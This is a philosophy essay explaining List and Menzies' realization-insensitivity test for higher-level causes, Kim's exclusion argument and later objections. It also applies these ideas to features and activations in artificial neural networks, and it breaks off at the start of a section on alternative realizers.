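# List and Menzies' realization-insensitivity test for higher-level causes, and its use on neural networks

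## Higher-level causes and the states that realize them

A higher-level property is one that a thing has in virtue of the state of its parts. Examples include the temperature of a gas, a person's pain and an animal's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. People cite such properties as causes, as when they say that heat burst a tank or that pain made someone get ice. But in each case a lower-level state, such as an arrangement of molecules or a pattern of firing neurons, seems enough by itself to bring about the effect. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over whether the higher-level property then causes anything.

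In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) argue that whether a higher-level property causes an effect is an empirical question, to be settled system by system. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect, and they show that a higher-level property can make the difference while the particular lower-level state that realizes it does not. This happens when the causal relation is realization-insensitive, meaning roughly that the effect would still have occurred if a different lower-level state had realized the property. Their main example comes from a monkey's brain. The question also arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers often explain a network's answer by something the network represents, although the answer also follows from the exact numbers inside it.

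### Supervenience and multiple realization

One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger, who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy sells for less than the original, and El Greco did not paint it, so price and authorship do not supervene on the paint. The arrangement of colours and shapes does, because nobody can change it without changing the molecules. The molecules do not supervene on the colours and shapes, however, because a restorer could move a few molecules without changing any colour or shape.

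The "cannot" in the definition can mean logical impossibility, or only impossibility given the laws of nature, such as the law that ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. List and Menzies want their account to cover the second, weaker kind, because many physicalists think that the mind depends on the brain in worlds like ours, but not as a matter of logic.

A realizer is a lower-level state whose presence guarantees a higher-level property on a given occasion. A property is multiply realizable when different states can realize it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this idea central to the philosophy of mind in 1967. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he observed that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can presumably all be hungry or in pain, but are unlikely to share a kind of brain state when they are, since reptiles, for example, lack the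 cortex that mammals have. If so, pain is not identical with any one kind of brain state. The theory Putnam attacked matched every mental kind to a neural kind, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out, a critic needs only one mental kind that different sorts of creature realize differently to refute it.

Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis, among others, reject this conclusion. They reply that humans and octopuses do not share a single property of pain. Pain-in-humans and pain-in-octopuses are different properties, each identical with its own physical state, and the shared name is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) says that this reply means giving up pain as a single natural kind. The reply is weaker when the physical state varies within one animal, because it would then have to split the property again for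 every small difference between occasions.

### The monkey's intention

List and Menzies were concerned with variation within a single animal. They took their case from work on neural prosthetics, devices meant to let paralysed people control a cursor or a robot arm by intention alone. For *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam and colleagues (2004) implanted electrodes in the brains of three monkeys, chiefly in the parietal reach region. Cells there carry more information about the goal of a reach, such as a piece of fruit, than about how the hand will get there, and they stay active while the animal plans a movement and holds it back.

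Each session began with real reaches. A monkey touched a central green cue, a second cue flashed for 300 milliseconds in the periphery, and after a delay of about a second and a half the monkey reached for where the second cue had flashed. The researchers used these trials to learn which neural activity went with which target. In the second part of the session, a computer used 900 milliseconds of activity from the delay to predict which target the monkey intended to reach. If the prediction was right, a cursor appeared at that target and the monkey got a reward. If the monkey moved its hand during the delay, the trial ended.

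Using eight cells from the parietal reach region, the computer picked the correct one of four targets in 64.4% of trials and, in another session, the correct one of six in 63.6%. Using sixteen cells from the dorsal premotor cortex, which is further along the pathway towards movement, it picked the correct one of eight in 67.5% of trials, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. List and Menzies mistakenly attribute this last figure to the parietal reach region and describe it as a prediction of the monkeys' reaching behaviour, but the monkeys kept their hands still during decoding. The philosophical example still works because it requires only an intention that shows in neural activity and ordinarily leads to a reach.

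In the example, the monkey's intention constrains its neurons only loosely. As List and Menzies describe the recordings, the signal lay in average firing rates, in spikes per second, and a rate leaves the timing of individual spikes open. Nine spikes in a 900-millisecond window make a rate of ten per second wherever in the window they fall. If time is divided into one-millisecond steps, there are about 10²¹ ways to place those spikes for a single cell. So when the monkey intends to reach for a certain target, one of an enormous number of possible firing patterns realizes that intention. If the monkey then reaches, the question is whether the intention or that particular firing pattern caused the reach.

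### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's answer, which he developed between 1989 and 2005, was that the firing pattern did, and that the intention did nothing further. He aimed the argument at non-reductive physicalism, the popular view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, supervene on them, and are causes all the same. Write M for the higher-level property (here the intention), N for its actual realizer (the firing pattern) and B for the effect (the reach). In a simplified form the argument has four steps:

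1. M supervenes on N but is not identical with it, because other firing patterns could have realized M.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. B is a physical event, and N is sufficient for it.
3. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. (This is the exclusion principle.)
4. Therefore M does not cause B. The neural state leaves the intention no causal work to do.

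Kim applied the same reasoning to mental states that lead to other mental states. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri lay out the steps in *The "Supervenience Argument"*. Suppose one mental property causes another. The second has a physical base, and Kim holds that a cause of the second must also cause that base. But the first property has a physical base too, which already suffices for the base of the second, so the exclusion principle rules out the first mental property as a cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think the argument proves less than Kim supposed. To make it valid, they have to add an assumption about when two events are the same event. They argue that this assumption could by itself imply that non-reductive physicalism is false, in which case the argument begs the question.

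Kim rejected the obvious solution that both properties cause the reach, as two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot. He argued that such overdetermination requires separate and independent causal chains, and M and N are not independent. List and Menzies also see a difference between the two cases. It makes sense to ask whether the prisoner would have died if only the first soldier had fired, but not what the monkey would have done with N present and M absent, because N guarantees M.

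*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) states the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that necessitate them; every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms; some events have causal explanations in mental terms; and an event with a complete causal explanation in one set of terms has none in any other. The fourth claim, the exclusion principle, has no special standing among them, and many philosophers reject it. But they need a reason to reject it, and that reason has to come from an account of what causes are.

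List and Menzies think the argument fails because it treats being sufficient for an effect as causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill does something sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but the pill is not the cause, since he would not have become pregnant anyway. Step 2 establishes only that N is sufficient. Kim would have rejected this diagnosis because by causation he meant production, in which one thing generates another, and he thought this a stronger relation than any dependence of effect on cause. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, from whom he took the notion, ever explained production, whereas difference-making has clear conditions and is what controlled experiments test. That is a good reason to work with difference-making, but it does not refute someone who still thinks there is a further fact about which state produced the effect. Such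 a person will take the results of any experiment on differences to be about something other than production.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo had earlier described a case in which the exclusion principle leads to an odd conclusion. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at all red objects and at nothing else. The pigeon then sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, and its redness supervenes on its being crimson, so by the exclusion principle its redness did not cause the peck. Most people would say that the redness caused the peck and the crimson did not. Naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a scarlet target.

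A cause should be specific enough that the effect occurs whenever the cause does, and no more specific than that. If a pigeon pecks at any shade of red but ignores green, "crimson" is too specific to be the cause of its peck and "coloured" is too general.

By this standard, the intention looks like the better candidate in the monkey too, and the exact timing of the spikes looks like surplus detail. But this assumes that the monkey would have made the same reach with the same intention and a different firing pattern. We know how the pigeon treats other shades of red because that is stipulated in the example, whereas the assumption about the monkey is a claim about a real brain. The recordings make it plausible, since a decoder trained on earlier trials still worked on later ones, when the spikes are very unlikely to have fallen at exactly the same moments. They don't establish it, because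 Musallam and colleagues decoded the monkeys' intentions without replacing one firing pattern with another.

### The same question in a neural network

An experimenter can do just that in an artificial neural network, which is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in stages, or layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large network has many billions, until the outputs are good. After that, the weights usually stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. Model size generally means the number of weights.

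The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A direction in this activation space gives each neuron a fixed weight, and a point's score along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer they compute a separate list of activations for every token position in the sequence.

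A feature is a property of the input or context that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. Researchers often identify a feature with a direction in activation space. For example, a high score along one direction may indicate French text. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task, such as making the verb agree with a plural subject.

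In a layer of only two neurons, the French feature might be present whenever a score, 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, is at least 3. Activations of 5 and 0 give a score of exactly 3, and so do activations of 1 and 3. The feature is equally present in both cases, although a different neuron is more active in each. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, fixing the score along one direction leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the activations can vary. The feature is therefore multiply realized, much as many spike trains can realize one firing rate. It also supervenes on the activations, provided the weights stay the same. In a network with different weights, activations of 5 and 0 might have nothing to do with French.

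Suppose the network answers in French. We could explain this by saying that it represented the text as French, or by citing its exact activations. Given the weights, the complete set of activations at a layer (at every token position, if the model is a language model) determines everything the later layers compute, so it is sufficient for the answer. The French feature supervenes on these activations. Kim's four steps then apply as they did for the monkey, and they leave the feature no causal role. His extension of the argument to one mental state causing another also applies, because arrows in circuit diagrams often run from one feature to another.

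The exclusion argument also applies to exact activations. The *Mental Causation* entry stresses that exclusion threatens every property that physical systems can realize in more than one way, including biological and geological properties. An activation of 5 is such a property, because different chips realize it in different patterns of charge. By the exclusion principle, the charges would rule out the activation as a cause. Some philosophers take this generality as a sign that something is wrong with the principle; others reply that biological and geological properties were never guaranteed to be causes. Either way, the principle gives no reason to prefer activations to features as causes.

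Whether the feature or the exact pattern counts as the cause depends on how the later layers work. If the two neurons affect those layers only through their score along the French direction, then activations of 1 and 3 would have led to the same answer as 5 and 0, and the exact pattern is to the feature as crimson is to red. If some later neuron responds to the first neuron alone, the two patterns may lead to different answers, even though the feature is present in both. The arithmetic that makes the feature multiply realizable does not determine which of these cases holds.

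The alternative realizations also extend beyond one layer on one input. The same feature may appear at a different token position when someone rewords the sentence. It may appear in a second network that differs from the first only in its random seed, which determines the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. The second network ends up with different weights and may spread the feature over different neurons. The feature may also appear in a model ten times the size, whose neurons can't be matched one by one with those of the first. Variation within one network is like variation among the firing patterns of one monkey, while comparisons between networks are closer to Putnam's comparison of mammals and mollusks. Kim and Lewis's reply regains some of its force when we compare networks, because one must first show that the two networks have a feature in common.

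All of this would remain plausible conjecture for the monkey. But an experimenter working with a neural network can record every activation, replace some of them with their values from a different input, run the remaining layers, and see whether the answer changes.

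## The test as List and Menzies define it

An experimenter who replaces one firing pattern with another has to know what to look for afterwards. List and Menzies look for two things. On their account, the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G when both of these conditions hold:

- Presence condition: every relevantly similar situation that has F also has G.
- Absence condition: every relevantly similar situation that lacks F also lacks G.

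A property that meets both conditions is a difference-making cause of the effect. List and Menzies follow Kim in calling properties causes as a shorthand. Strictly speaking, the cause of the monkey's reach is an instance of the property, namely this monkey's having this intention on this occasion.

### Doses of a drug

Suppose a patient can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg of a drug. Any dose of 150 mg or more cures the illness, and no smaller dose does. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. This patient's dose was above 50 mg, at least 150 mg, and exactly 150 mg. Someone might offer any of these three true descriptions as the cause of the recovery, and the two conditions determine which one qualifies.

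| Candidate cause | Doses that fit it | Do they all cure? | Other doses | Do they all fail to cure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 mg | 100, 150, 200 | No, 100 does not | 0, 50 | Yes |
| At least 150 mg | 150, 200 | Yes | 0, 50, 100 | Yes |
| Exactly 150 mg | 150 | Yes | 0, 50, 100, 200 | No, 200 cures |

Only "at least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "Above 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because a patient on 100 mg has had more than 50 mg and is still ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because a patient on 200 mg recovers without having taken exactly 150 mg. The presence condition thus removes candidates that are too general, and the absence condition removes those that are too specific. Together they make precise the idea that "coloured" is too general and "crimson" too specific to be the cause of the pigeon's peck.

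The dose has five possible values, but each candidate is a yes-or-no property, and the test compares having it with not having it. A narrower comparison can give a different answer. Taking exactly 150 mg rather than 100 mg did make the difference between recovery and illness. Weslake similarly observes in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* that it seems correct to say the pigeon pecked because the object was crimson rather than black, even if it did not peck because the object was crimson rather than any other colour.

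The answer also depends on which doses are considered. If nobody could have taken more than 150 mg, "exactly 150 mg" and "at least 150 mg" would be true in the same situations, and both would pass. So the test needs a definition of "relevantly similar".

### Spheres of similar worlds

List and Menzies turn the two conditions into counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were so. The presence condition becomes "if F were present, G would be present", and the absence condition becomes "if F were absent, G would be absent". They then use David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals, which ranks possible worlds (complete ways that things could have been) by their similarity to the actual world.

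One can picture the ranking as nested spheres around the actual world, the largest of which contains all the worlds under consideration. If one world lies inside a sphere and another lies outside it, the first is more similar to the actual world. For any supposition P that is not contradictory, there is a smallest sphere that contains at least one world where P holds. The P-worlds in that sphere are the closest P-worlds. "If P were so, Q would be so" is true exactly when Q holds in all of the closest P-worlds.

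When F is actually present, the closest F-worlds all lie in the innermost sphere, because that sphere contains the actual world, which is an F-world. The presence condition therefore concerns only the innermost sphere. The absence condition concerns the closest worlds without F, which lie in the smallest sphere that contains any, whether that is the innermost sphere or a larger one.

Lewis held that the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself. This requirement is called strong centring. List and Menzies instead adopt weak centring, which requires the innermost sphere to contain the actual world but allows it to contain other worlds that count as equally similar.

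Their main reason is that under strong centring, the presence condition holds automatically whenever F and G are both present in the actual world, because the actual world is then the closest world with F. "Above 50 mg" would therefore qualify as a cause of the patient's recovery. The patient did take more than 50 mg and did recover, which would satisfy the presence condition, and patients on 0 or 50 mg stay ill, which satisfies the absence condition. This candidate is ruled out only if the innermost sphere includes a world in which the patient takes 100 mg.

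They also give two reasons against strong centring that have nothing to do with causation. First, Lewis himself thought that some respects of similarity and difference don't affect the ranking of worlds, so a world that differs from the actual one only in those respects should rank equally with it. Second, nobody should infer "if I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet" from "if I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet". Yet under strong centring, an inference of this form can never lead from truth to falsehood when the suppositions are in fact true. List and Menzies find this hard to accept, because people rely on such conditionals to make predictions and decisions before they know whether the suppositions will come true.

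Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, disputes two of the three reasons, though not the main one, and objects that the theory doesn't specify how large the innermost sphere is. But with only one world to check, a presence condition of this form would be empty.

List and Menzies also forbid "backtracking", or reasoning about what would have happened by working backwards from an effect to its cause and then forwards to another effect. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer and then brings a storm. Without the ban, we could reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure must have been steady, so there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall would then count as a cause of the storm. List and Menzies don't choose between the available ways of banning backtracking. Lewis supposes a small miracle that interrupts the normal course of events.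 James Woodward, whose theory of causation centres on experimental manipulation, supposes an intervention that changes the barometer from outside without changing the pressure.

### When a property and its realizer are both causes

Let M again be the monkey's intention, N the firing pattern that realizes it, and B the reach. N is present in the actual world, and M is present in every world where N is. Under Kim's exclusion principle, if N is sufficient for B, then M does not cause B. List and Menzies also consider a version they think more plausible, which replaces sufficiency with causation, so that a property and its realizer never both cause the same effect. This revised principle is true if the presence and absence conditions for M and for N can never all hold together.

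If M meets its presence condition, N meets its own too. M and N are both actually present, so the closest M-worlds and N-worlds lie in the innermost sphere. Every N-world there is also an M-world, so if all the M-worlds there have B, all the N-worlds there do too.

That leaves N's absence condition, which requires B to be absent from all the closest worlds without N. Suppose that M meets its absence condition. Then N meets its own if and only if B is absent from all the closest non-N worlds that are M-worlds. In other words, one needs to check only those worlds where the intention is still there but a different firing pattern realizes it. The proof has five steps:

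1. Every N-world is an M-world, so every world without M is also a world without N.
2. Any sphere that contains a world without M therefore contains a world without N. So the smallest sphere that contains a non-N world is no larger than the smallest sphere that contains a non-M world.
3. Consider a closest non-N world that also lacks M. By step 2 it lies within the smallest sphere that contains a non-M world, so it is one of the closest non-M worlds.
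4. M meets its absence condition, so B is absent from that world.
5. All the other closest non-N worlds are M-worlds. Hence B is absent from every closest non-N world exactly when it is absent from every one of these.

Let min(P) be the smallest sphere that contains a P-world. Since N ⊆ M, we have ¬M ⊆ ¬N, and so min(¬N) ⊆ min(¬M). Then min(¬N) ∩ ¬M ⊆ min(¬M) ∩ ¬M ⊆ ¬B, where the last inclusion is M's absence condition. Only the part of min(¬N) ∩ ¬N inside M is left to check.

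Putting these pieces together gives what List and Menzies call the compatibility result. M and N are both difference-making causes of B if and only if:

- B is present in all the closest M-worlds;
- B is absent from all the closest non-M worlds; and
- B is absent from all the closest non-N worlds that are M-worlds.

The first two clauses restate that M is a cause of B. The third defines a realization-sensitive relation between M and B. So if M is a cause of B, its realizer is also a cause exactly when the relation is realization-sensitive. All three clauses can hold together, so the revised exclusion principle is not guaranteed by logic or by the meaning of "cause", and it holds in only some systems.

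### Downward and upward exclusion

When only one of the two properties is a cause, it excludes the other. In downward exclusion, M is the cause and N is not. This happens exactly when M meets its presence and absence conditions and at least one of the closest worlds without N still contains both M and B. If there is such a world, the relation between M and B is realization-insensitive.

In the drug example, M is "at least 150 mg" and N is "exactly 150 mg", the way the patient happened to realize M. If the patient takes 200 mg instead, N is absent but M and the recovery are both still present. List and Menzies (2017) give another example in *My brain made me do it*, in which a sealed flask of water boils and breaks. Its exact molecular state was sufficient for the break, but if the molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken.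 The difference-making cause is therefore the boiling, not the exact molecular state. In such cases M causes the effect although its realizer does not. This conflicts with Kim's principle that a higher-level property inherits its causal powers from its realizer, which is why many philosophers find it hard to believe.

Upward exclusion is the reverse case, in which N is a difference-making cause and M is not. This can happen in two ways, because M can fail either condition for difference-making.

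M may fail the presence condition, because B is absent from some closest M-world that lacks N. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson objects, crimson would cause its peck and red would not, since the bird would ignore a scarlet target. In Weslake's example, a neural pattern realizes a person's nervousness and makes a difference to the strength of an electromagnetic field. If the same feeling could easily have occurred with a different pattern and a different field strength, then the feeling did not cause the field to have the strength it has. Similarly, in the drug example, "at least 150 mg" guarantees "above 50 mg" and causes the recovery, while "above 50 mg" does not cause it.

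M may instead fail the absence condition, because B is present in some closest non-M world that lies further out than the closest non-N worlds. Suppose a slightly different firing pattern would have been too weak to move the monkey's arm, but without any intention to reach, the monkey would have made the same movement out of fright. The firing pattern passes the test because the arm stays still in the closest worlds without that pattern, whereas the intention fails because the arm would have moved without it.

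List and Menzies note that what counts as the cause depends on how one describes the effect. A coarse effect, such as reaching for the fruit, usually has a coarse cause. But if the animal makes a specific movement only in one neural state, that neural state is the cause of the movement. The question "does the intention cause behaviour?" therefore can't be answered without specifying the behaviour.

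### "Some" closest realizer

Realization-insensitivity requires the effect to occur in at least one of the closest non-N worlds that are M-worlds. It need not occur in all of them. More distant worlds are irrelevant, so a strange firing pattern that would have caused a seizure doesn't matter if it occurs only there. This requirement is much weaker than the common gloss, which is that the effect would have followed however the property had been realized.

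A causal relation can be insensitive even if one of the nearest alternative realizers would have prevented the effect. Suppose that in every world of the innermost sphere the monkey's intention has its actual realizer, and the monkey reaches. In the next sphere out, one of two other patterns realizes the intention. The monkey reaches with one of them, but with the other the spikes come too late and the arm stays still. In all the closest worlds where the monkey has no intention to reach, it does not reach. The intention then meets both conditions, so it is a cause, and its relation to the reach is insensitive.

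List and Menzies use the weak word "some" because N's absence condition covers all the closest non-N worlds, so a single counterexample refutes it. In this example, the first alternative pattern is that counterexample, so the actual pattern is not a difference-making cause. If they had defined insensitivity with "all", the relation would not have counted as insensitive, even though the actual pattern would still have failed the absence condition. Insensitivity would then no longer have marked exactly the cases in which a cause excludes its realizer.

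M is a cause if it meets the presence and absence conditions, whether or not its relation to the effect is realization-insensitive. Insensitivity determines whether N is also a cause. In their 2017 paper, List and Menzies describe downward exclusion as the case in which M meets both conditions and its relation to the effect is also insensitive.

The mistake is understandable because the presence condition already requires some insensitivity. If other realizers of M occur in the innermost sphere, M can be a cause only if B follows from every one of them. List and Menzies connect this with a story of Lewis's. He writes a strong letter of recommendation, and X gets a job that would otherwise have gone to Y. Y takes a job in a distant city instead, marries someone there and has children, and one of her descendants later dies. Without the letter that descendant would never have been born, and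 so would never have died, but few people would say that the letter caused the death. Woodward explains that the chain was fragile, since Y might have left a party a little earlier and never met her husband. He requires robustness in addition to the ordinary counterfactuals. On List and Menzies' account the presence condition already includes this requirement, because the innermost sphere contains worlds where Lewis writes the letter and Y goes home early.

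If M is a cause, the choice between "some" and "all" can change the result for actual alternative realizers only when the innermost sphere lies wholly within N, as it did in the example of the late spikes. The presence condition then doesn't cover other realizers, so one has to look at a wider sphere, where some may preserve the effect and others may not. If the innermost sphere instead contains at least one world where something other than N realizes M, it is also the smallest sphere with a non-N world. The closest non-N worlds that are M-worlds all lie in it, and the presence condition guarantees B in every one of them, so the relation is insensitive under either wording.

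It follows that a realization-sensitive cause can exist only if no other realizer of M occurs in the innermost sphere. If the sphere also includes the nearest alternatives, a property whose effect depends on its exact realizer fails the presence condition and so does not count as a cause.

Sometimes none of the closest non-N worlds is an M-world, so there is no alternative realizer to check. In Jäger's example, scientists put one crimson disk and one blue disk into a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon, which pecks at all and only red objects, pecks. Had the disk not been crimson, it would have been blue, so none of the closest non-crimson worlds has a red disk. The definition of sensitivity requires B to be absent from all the closest non-N worlds that are M-worlds, a condition that is trivially met when there are no such worlds. The relation between redness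 and the peck therefore counts as sensitive, and crimson counts as a cause alongside red.

Yet the pigeon would still have pecked at a scarlet disk if there had been one. List and Menzies explain sensitivity informally by saying that small changes in how M is realized would remove the effect. That explanation does not fit the box, where the relation is sensitive only because no small change was available. So a verdict of "sensitive" can mean either that the nearest alternative realizers fail to produce the effect or merely that the nearest worlds contain no alternative realizer, and anyone who reports the verdict should say which.

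### Sensitivity and identity

If an effect of M depends on M having the exact realizer it has, one might wonder whether M is just that realizer. List and Menzies suggest in a note that realization-sensitivity might be a plausible criterion for treating a higher-level property as identical to its physical realizer. They allow that some mental properties may turn out to be identical to neural ones, and consider this an empirical question.

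Weslake shows that the suggestion needs qualification. Suppose that a person's intention to dial a certain phone number makes a difference both to whether they dial it and to whether their hand shakes. In the nearest worlds where the intention is present but the actual neural pattern is absent, the person still dials, but their hand doesn't shake. The intention's relation to the dialling is insensitive, so the neural pattern does not cause the dialling. The intention's relation to the shaking is sensitive, so the intention and the pattern both cause the shaking.

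Whether a property is sensitive therefore depends on the effect being considered, whereas identity does not vary from one effect to another. The intention cannot be identical to the neural pattern when the hand shakes and distinct from it when the person dials. A criterion of identity would at least have to require sensitivity for all of the property's effects and exclude cases that are sensitive only by default. Even then, if another pattern could realize the same intention in a more distant possible world, the intention and the pattern are distinct properties, however closely their effects match in nearby worlds.

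The phone example also depends on where one draws the innermost sphere. For the intention to cause the shaking, the hand must shake in every world of that sphere where the person has the intention. Worlds where the person has the intention but a different neural pattern must therefore lie outside the sphere. Otherwise, the intention would fail the presence condition for the shaking, and the neural pattern could be the shaking's only cause. The verdict on the dialling would be the same in either case.

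### Restrictions and later wordings

List and Menzies restrict their results to deterministic systems. If a monkey's intention leads to a reach nineteen times in twenty, it fails the presence condition if any of the failures lies in the innermost sphere. List and Menzies think the account extends easily to probabilities, but expect the results about exclusion to become more technical. In a deterministic system, N automatically meets the presence condition when M does, but with probabilities this step needs an extra assumption. List and Menzies show in the 2017 paper that a high probability of the effect given M carries over to N if learning N in addition to M would leave that probability unchanged.

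They also set aside pre-emption and overdetermination. Suppose one assassin shoots a victim, and a second would have fired if the first had not. The first shot kills the victim, but the victim would have died without it, so the shot fails the absence condition. Each shot also fails that condition if both assassins fire at once and either shot would have been enough. In any system with this kind of backup, a property can fail the test and still be a cause in the ordinary sense, so the account needs to be extended to handle these cases.

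Finally, they treat every cause and effect as either present or absent, and regard this as a simplification. Weslake argues that it hides a substantive choice. Suppose a plant dies if it gets no water or too much, and lives if it gets a moderate amount. Nobody waters it, and it dies. If the absence of this cause means any other amount of water, the lack of water did not make a difference, because too much water would also have killed the plant. Yet the lack of water plainly did kill it. Woodward's theory avoids this result because it requires only that some change to the cause would change the effect. But that weaker requirement also makes crimson a cause of the pigeon's peck, because a change from crimson to green would have prevented it. List and Menzies can keep their own requirement and still give the right answer about the plant if worlds where someone floods it are ranked as less similar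 to the actual world than worlds where someone waters it normally.

In a companion paper, *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, Menzies and List (2010) defended the view that higher-level properties have causal powers different from those of their realizers. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, describe how its formulation differs. Menzies and List represent causes and effects as variables, which may have more than two values, and state causal claims as contrasts between those values. They also interpret "if F were present" as "if an intervention in an ideal experiment made F present". For yes-or-no properties, the two conditions remain the same.

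Framing the test in terms of interventions justifies weak centring more directly. Even when F and G are both actually present, G might not be present if an experimenter brought F about, so the presence condition can fail. This framing also brings the test closer to one that researchers could carry out in a laboratory. But an instruction to remove the actual firing pattern by an intervention is incomplete, because the experimenter could replace it with another pattern that realizes the same intention or with one that realizes no intention. The absence condition for N may hold in one case and fail in the other.

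## Choosing which alternative realizers count

To judge whether the monkey's firing pattern N caused the reach, one has to decide what would have occurred in place of N. One could choose the alternative most similar to N, count every alternative relevant to the question, or count only alternatives that some mechanism would have produced.

### The closest alternative

List and Menzies choose alternative realizers by similarity. They think it natural to suppose that if the pigeon's target had not been crimson, it would have been some other shade of red, and they make the same assumption about firing patterns. Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, explains why this sounds right for colours. Models of colour locate each shade by its hue, saturation and lightness, so one can measure the distance between two shades, and crimson's nearest neighbours are other reds. The assumption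 also fits a rule in simple counterfactual theories such as Lewis's, that when we imagine an event away, we remove it completely but change no more than that requires. For example, if we imagine that Socrates did not drink the hemlock, having him sip it would not remove the event completely, and having him fall off a cliff instead would add an unnecessary change.

The same rule gives a plausible answer for the monkey. Moving a single spike by a millisecond is enough to change the exact firing pattern, but the firing rate stays the same, and presumably the intention does too.

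Kertész doubts that the rule works as well for realizers in general. The realizers of a higher-level property may have almost nothing physical in common, as with coins, banknotes and bank records, which all realize money. In that case, the most similar world without the actual realizer may contain no realizer at all. List and Menzies reject Yablo's view that a mental property is related to its neural realizers as red is related to its shades. Yet Kertész argues that their assumption about the nearest alternative seems natural mainly because they introduce it with colours. He takes the underlying question from Shapiro's *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*. Shapiro thinks that List and Menzies put too much weight on the distinction between sensitive and insensitive properties. The monkey is an easy case for them because its alternative firing patterns differ only in timing,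 whereas hunger in mammals and mollusks would be much harder.

### A box with no other red disk

Even with colours, the nearest alternative need not be another red. In Jäger's example, a box holds one crimson disk and one blue disk, so the nearest alternative to crimson is blue. He uses the example to object that List and Menzies' absence condition lets crimson count as a cause of the peck.

Let R stand for the disk's being red, C for its being crimson and B for the peck, and write P □→ Q for "if P were so, Q would be so". The derivation runs as follows:

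1. Red is a cause of the peck, so it meets the absence condition: ¬R □→ ¬B.
2. Every crimson disk is red, so a disk that is not red is not crimson either. We can therefore rewrite step 1 as (¬C ∧ ¬R) □→ ¬B.
3. The only other disk is blue: ¬C □→ ¬R.
4. By step 3, the closest worlds without a crimson disk all lack a red disk too. They are therefore also the closest worlds in which the disk is neither crimson nor red, and by step 2 the pigeon does not peck in any of them.
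5. Hence ¬C □→ ¬B, so crimson meets the absence condition.

Crimson also meets the presence condition, because red does and every crimson disk is red. The only assumptions are that red is a cause and that the box holds no other red disk. To avoid the conclusion, List and Menzies would have to reject step 3 and treat a world with a scarlet disk as close, even though no scarlet disk was available.

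Jäger considers the conclusion plainly wrong, because the exact shade seems as superfluous here as it did in the original story. He compares it with Yablo's example of Socrates, who guzzles his hemlock and dies. Ordinarily the guzzling would make no difference, since he would otherwise have drunk the hemlock more neatly. But suppose Socrates is such a sloppy eater that he can't drink without guzzling. If he had not guzzled the hemlock, he would not have drunk it and would have lived. The guzzling now meets the absence condition, although it has nothing to do with how hemlock kills.

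Weslake raises a similar objection. Neither Yablo nor List and Menzies explain how the target in the original pigeon story came to be crimson, so the story doesn't settle what colour it would otherwise have been. Readers still judge at once that its redness caused the peck, perhaps because they assume that another red would have replaced the crimson. Weslake tests this with two versions of the story. In one, the target would otherwise have been a different shade of red, and in the other it would not have been red at all. He claims that our judgement about the cause is the same in both. If he is right, the judgement can't depend on what would have replaced the crimson.

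Weslake relies on his own intuition about the case, but there is a good explanation for why the judgement stays the same. His two versions differ in where the target came from, while the pigeon responds to colours in the same way in both. The closest-alternative test mixes the target's source with the pigeon's responses, so its result describes this pigeon and this box together. Crimson is a reasonable result for that combination, since anyone predicting the pigeon's behaviour from draws out of that box could use "crimson" and "red" interchangeably. But it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the pigeon responds to.

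### Every relevant alternative

Weslake offers a formulation that does not depend on what would have replaced the cause. F makes a difference to G if both of these hold:

- for all relevant ways in which F could have been present, G would have been present;
- for all relevant ways in which F could have been absent, G would have been absent.

Being scarlet is a relevant way of not being crimson, whatever the box contains, so crimson fails. The word "relevant" excludes freak cases, such as one where the target is red but something improbable stops the bird from pecking. List and Menzies' initial idea concerned all relevantly similar situations, and Weslake thinks this wording is closer to that idea than their later wording in terms of the closest worlds.

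M's presence condition now covers every relevant realizer, so M and N can both be causes only if N is M's only relevant realizer.

This makes the test harder for M to pass. M fails if even one relevant realizer does not produce B, however different that realizer is from N. The result therefore depends heavily on which realizers count as relevant, and the formulation does not specify this. Researchers who represent the cause as a variable in a causal model decide it when they list the variable's possible values. For example, crimson is excluded as the cause of the peck if the colour variable's values are crimson, scarlet and blue, but not if they are only crimson and blue.

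Weslake does not accept this formulation as an account of causation. He prefers Woodward's weaker requirement, under which crimson is also a cause, though "red" is the better explanation.

### An alternative that something would supply

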